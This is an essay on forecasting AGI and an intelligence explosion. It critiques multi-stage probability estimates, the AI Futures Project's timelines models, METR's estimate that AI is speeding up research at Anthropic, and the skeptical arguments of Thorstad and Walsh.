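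Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities, so they had already allowed for how each step affects the next. This answers the complaint that the steps are related, but not Christiano's main point. Using conditional probabilities still means treating the whole forecast as a failure if robots fall short, even when exceptional algorithms could have compensated.

Christiano also asked why a war should count as a separate step when it would make AGI harder to build, not impossible. Sanders explained that the 70% is the chance that wars won't delay AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars wouldn't. Another commenter said a war over Taiwan might speed up AI development, and put the chance of this at perhaps 20%. The list includes events that could delay AGI but omits any that could speed it up.

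Others said the essay relied on what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone divides any event into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability, the product will be tiny, even for events that have happened. One commenter quoted a defence of the method, which businesses use quite successfully to estimate how many potential customers will buy something. But a business can measure how many people complete each stage, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess the probability of each one.

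The definition also makes the task unusually hard. Sanders doubted, for instance, that an AI could quickly learn to be an excellent swimming instructor, and said he would have given a higher probability for AI merely as intelligent as people. An intelligence explosion would require AI that can improve AI, but it wouldn't require AI that can teach swimming, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the probability of the Singularity.

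### Shared causes and missing routes

Both calculations can be badly wrong if the forecaster ignores what the routes or steps have in common. The three routes with chances of 30%, 20% and 10% gave about a 50% chance that at least one would succeed because they were independent. If the less likely routes succeeded only in futures where the most likely one also did, that chance would be 30%. If no two routes could succeed together, it would be 60%.

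When every step is necessary and the steps share a cause of success, multiplying their individual chances underestimates the chance that they all succeed. For example, five steps might all depend on whether AI greatly speeds up research, which has an even chance of happening. If each step has a 90% chance of success when it does and a 10% chance when it doesn't, each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those overall chances gives 3%, but the true chance that all five succeed is about 30%.

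Conditional probabilities would give the right answer if the forecaster raised them enough. If the first step succeeded, the chance of the second would rise from 50% to 82%, and the chance of each of the remaining three would be about 90%. People may find it hard to imagine each success clearly enough to make such large adjustments.

Missing alternatives matter even more. Suppose that whenever one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps failed, there was an even chance of finding a way around it. The 60% chance for robots would become 80%, and the 16% chance for running costs would become 58%. The combined probability of all ten steps would rise from 0.4% to 12%. By comparison, adding an overlooked fourth route with a 10% chance to the three independent routes would raise their combined chance only from 50% to 55%.

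Forecasters can also overlook a necessary step, which makes either calculation too optimistic. If the missing step had a 50% chance of success, including it would halve the result of the ten-step calculation and the chance of any route that depended on it.

A more realistic forecast combines the two methods by multiplying the steps within each route and counting any shared step only once. All three of Eth's routes need a great deal of computing power, for example. Suppose there is an even chance that enough will be available, and that if it is, the routes have chances of 60%, 40% and 20%. Each route's overall chance is still 30%, 20% or 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

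0.5 × [1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8)] = 0.404

or about 40% instead of 50%, because a shortage of computing power would stop all three routes at once.

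## Can the Singularity be dated from AI's work on AI research?

Forecasters can date an intelligence explosion from AI's work on AI research, but the date has moved by several years in the past twelve months. They forecast one chain of events instead of the long list of technologies. In this chain, AI takes over an AI company's programming, then the rest of its research, and then improves itself with little human help. AI companies already record the early part of this chain, so forecasters can check their estimates every few months.

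### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Its main milestones are:

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
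| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

No company is likely to face either of the first two choices, so people could disagree for months about whether AI had passed those tests.

The group first dated the Automated Coder from time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI could do eight-hour tasks and its time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach tasks that take a working month in about 18 months, and tasks that take a working year in about 32. The date therefore depends on how long a task an Automated Coder must handle. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear any finite length would be enough.

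They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, find how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. If uplift is 1.5 and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, then in six months engineers will be twice as fast as they were without AI, and in eighteen months they will be five times as fast.

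Revenue is another possible guide. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, not far below the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But revenue trends often change, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

*AI 2027* estimated the gaps between later milestones by taking the time people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then dividing it by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need four years and AI makes research five times faster, the gap is about ten months. It is shorter still if the speed-up grows along the way.

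The current model simulates this feedback. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments with the same staff, and better research taste (skill at choosing experiments) lets it learn more from each one. Both lead to better algorithms, which make the next AI better at coding and at choosing experiments. After the Automated Coder arrives, the length of the remaining gap depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves.

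### The curve that reached infinity anyway

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the first model. In some of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 36 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length.

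This means the forecast depends little on how capable AI is now. In the earlier example, AI that starts with eight-hour tasks would reach year-long tasks in about 23 months on the accelerating curve. AI that starts with one-minute tasks would take only ten months longer. With steady doublings, the lower start would add almost three years. The critique concluded that the forecast depended mostly on the choice of curve, and that the accelerating curve had little support in the data.

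Eli Lifland, who led the timelines forecast, accepted some of the corrections and changed the model. He defended the idea that growth could accelerate, because an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. He also noted that the model gave weight to steady exponential growth, and argued that people need a best guess even when several curves fit the data.

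That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the acceleration should begin. Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections, and to 2035 by November. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median had earlier moved in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives it as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 at the end of 2022.

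*AI 2027* was somewhat faster than a median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four futures in five would be slower. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantities they could measure. By July they had raised this to about 75%. Uplift, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was much further behind, at about 17% of what they had predicted.

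### When does self-improvement speed up?

Let A be AI's capability and R the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model of progress is

growth rate of A = k × R^a × A^(−b)

Here k is a constant, a measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder further progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. If AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

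growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

Growth speeds up if a is greater than b. Suppose a − b is 0.3. Each doubling of capability then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes eight weeks. Mathematically, capability becomes infinite after 5.3 years, for the same reason as in hyperbolic population growth. If a − b is −0.3 instead, AI keeps improving itself but more and more slowly, and the tenth doubling takes six and a half years.

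Researchers usually estimate the ratio of a to b from periods when people did the research. If both research effort and capability grow steadily, capability doubles a/b times for each doubling of research effort. A ratio above 1 means self-improvement would speed up. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates included about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a central value of 1.2 for AI software and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

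These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the historical record can't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. A single speed-up can't settle it either. If AI suddenly doubles a company's research effort, progress gets faster even if b is greater than a, but the gain fades unless research effort keeps growing quickly. R can also grow faster than A for a while as AI takes over more tasks from people. Several doublings in a row, each faster than the last, would be stronger evidence if they happened after AI had taken over nearly all the work.

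### Do chips or experiments set the limit?

Research also needs computing power. AI researchers test an idea by training models with it, and some tests take weeks on expensive chips, however clever the researcher is. A huge increase in AI labour helps a lot if labour and computing can partly replace each other, but very little if they can't.

Suppose research output is the square root of the product of labour and computing. A millionfold increase in labour, with no extra computing, then raises output a thousandfold. If output is instead the harmonic mean of the two, which fits work where neither can easily replace the other, the same increase less than doubles output, assuming labour and computing start equal.

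In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth, using data from four AI companies. In their basic calculation, labour and computing could easily replace each other. When they accounted for the larger and larger models that experiments near the frontier need, labour could hardly replace computing. Whether a forecast predicts an explosion or a bottleneck can therefore depend on a single modelling decision.

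*AI 2027* answers this objection by arguing that smarter researchers use their computing power more efficiently. About half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold would make overall progress about five times faster, even with no extra chips. This works only if algorithmic progress can speed up that much without more experiments, which is the point in dispute. Research taste is supposed to make that possible, since someone who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Nobody knows how far an AI's research taste could surpass that of the best human researchers.

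### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research came in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing data on its models, computing power and staff and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

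The measurement relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate also depends on the choice of analysis, which the interval doesn't account for. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

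METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely largely on trust in METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, for the conclusion that nothing obvious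 would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's own statements were roughly consistent with METR's. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from a private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

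METR's estimate is of overall progress, so it is more impressive than a similar claim about staff productivity. If progress depended equally on labour and computing, as in the square-root example, speeding it up 1.7 times with the same chips would require employees to be about 2.9 times as productive. The estimate is also safer than asking employees how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models do speed programmers up, though METR's old method of measuring this has become unreliable. In the LessWrong discussion *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, sceptics of a reported fourfold gain in productivity guessed that employees' work had sped up by a factor closer to 1.55.

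### The November forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo's forecasts were the earliest in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

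Their main reason was METR's finding. They calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although uplift had seemed far behind the scenario earlier in the year. They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
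| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on recent measurements from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early.

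The February date deserves particular caution because, three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the simulations that match it leaves a small, unusual group, and the parameters that made those simulations fast may not be the reason AI research sped up. When Lifland and his colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They offer several possible explanations for the model's failure but no firm conclusion.

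The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the direction of the change sensible and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. If companies made no effort to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to such an AI by the end of 2028.

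These forecasts changed a lot in a few months. In January, Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts was still about 2035. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had been late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but changes this large suggest that their earlier ranges were too narrow, and the new ranges may also be too narrow.

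### Google and Epoch AI found less

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

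In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim and the October finding could both be true if the effect grew during the autumn, or if he meant AI's help with particular tasks. But the October finding came from a systematic assessment, while an executive promoting his company's progress has less reason to be careful about causes, so the interview is weak evidence that the assessment was wrong.

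Google's result doesn't refute METR's either. The two companies use AI differently and measure progress with different indices, and even at Anthropic the acceleration is hard to see in public data. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The internal models make steady acceleration look more likely. If AI is the main cause, other leading companies should see a similar acceleration in their own indices before long.

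Epoch AI tested the models directly on tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65% of the marks. By mid-November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

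Those are failures of research taste, the quality the AI Futures Project expects to matter most after coding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a second Epoch test and gives an early "No". Neither test contradicts a twofold speed-up, because AI can make researchers much faster without replacing any of them. The tests do make it harder to believe that AI will replace all of them within a few months, but with scores rising 17 points in a few weeks, this evidence could soon be out of date.

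Experts interpret AI's growing role in research in very different ways. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes some observers who see it as a step towards full automation and very rapid progress, and others who see it as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

### Thorstad's and Walsh's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that good ideas become harder to find. By 2014, for example, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

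That figure shows that b is greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that a be greater than b. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The ratio of a to b for chips is therefore about 5, and an explosion requires only that it exceed 1. Thorstad could answer that chips are exceptional, since "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the paper that measured the 18-fold increase, reports a ratio of only about a third for the American economy as a whole. The ratio for AI software could be closer to either figure.

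Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. For example, chess programs need roughly exponential increases in computing for steady gains in their Elo rating. But each 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Whether growth looks slow therefore depends on the scale. How much research an AI can do is the relevant measure for an intelligence explosion, and nobody has a good way to measure that across many generations of AI.

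His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI does 90% of a research project instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project is only ten times faster. Defenders can reply that a Superhuman AI Researcher would do the last 10% too. Human work would then no longer be a bottleneck, but chips, electricity, and the time it takes to train a model would still limit research.

One of the six arguments in computer scientist Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. This was a strong objection in 2017, when AI systems could beat champions at games but contributed almost nothing to designing their successors. METR's findings weaken it considerably. Part of it still holds, because Epoch's results show that models are still much better at carrying out research than at deciding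 what to try.

Walsh also doubts that human-level intelligence is a special threshold. Good's argument doesn't require it to be one, because AI would only have to be good enough at AI research.

Walsh also argues that each round of self-improvement might bring smaller gains than the last. If every gain is half the size of the previous one, the total can never exceed twice the first gain. This assumption is harsher than b exceeding a, which slows progress but never stops it. The limit could still be high. If each gain is 90% as large as the last, the total approaches ten times the first. Walsh thinks intelligence may have fundamental limits too, which is plausible, but he gives no reason to expect them to be close to the human level.

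He adds that some problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If adding one city to a delivery route doubled the work of finding the shortest route, a computer twice as fast could handle only one more city. But delivery companies rarely need the shortest route, and they can find very good ones quickly. AI researchers likewise only need methods that work better than the current ones.

The two men make a good case that a self-improving AI might level off. They don't show that it must do so before it greatly exceeds human ability, and they don't give a date by which progress should slow.

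### What a single chain avoids

Forecasters who follow this chain don't need to know whether nanotechnology or brain emulation will arrive first, or how either would affect the other. But if AI research stalls, their model includes no other route to greater-than-human intelligence.

They also avoid much of Popper's problem because they forecast how fast research will go, not what it will discover. An algorithm that nobody has thought of can raise the measured pace without appearing in the model. But the measurements won't reflect an unforeseen obstacle until it slows progress.

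Money and politics also make the date uncertain. The model needs a forecast of how much computing power companies will buy, and chip rules or a loss of investor confidence could upset that forecast. The November forecast also leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall chance is then 48%, so its arrival that year goes from probable to slightly less likely than not.

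Lifland and his colleagues want their forecast to cause such a slowdown. They call for companies to pause or pace frontier AI development, and for an international agreement to follow, because they think nobody will be ready to control a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2027. If companies and governments did as they ask, the date would pass without such a system, and nobody could tell from that alone whether the forecast had been right.
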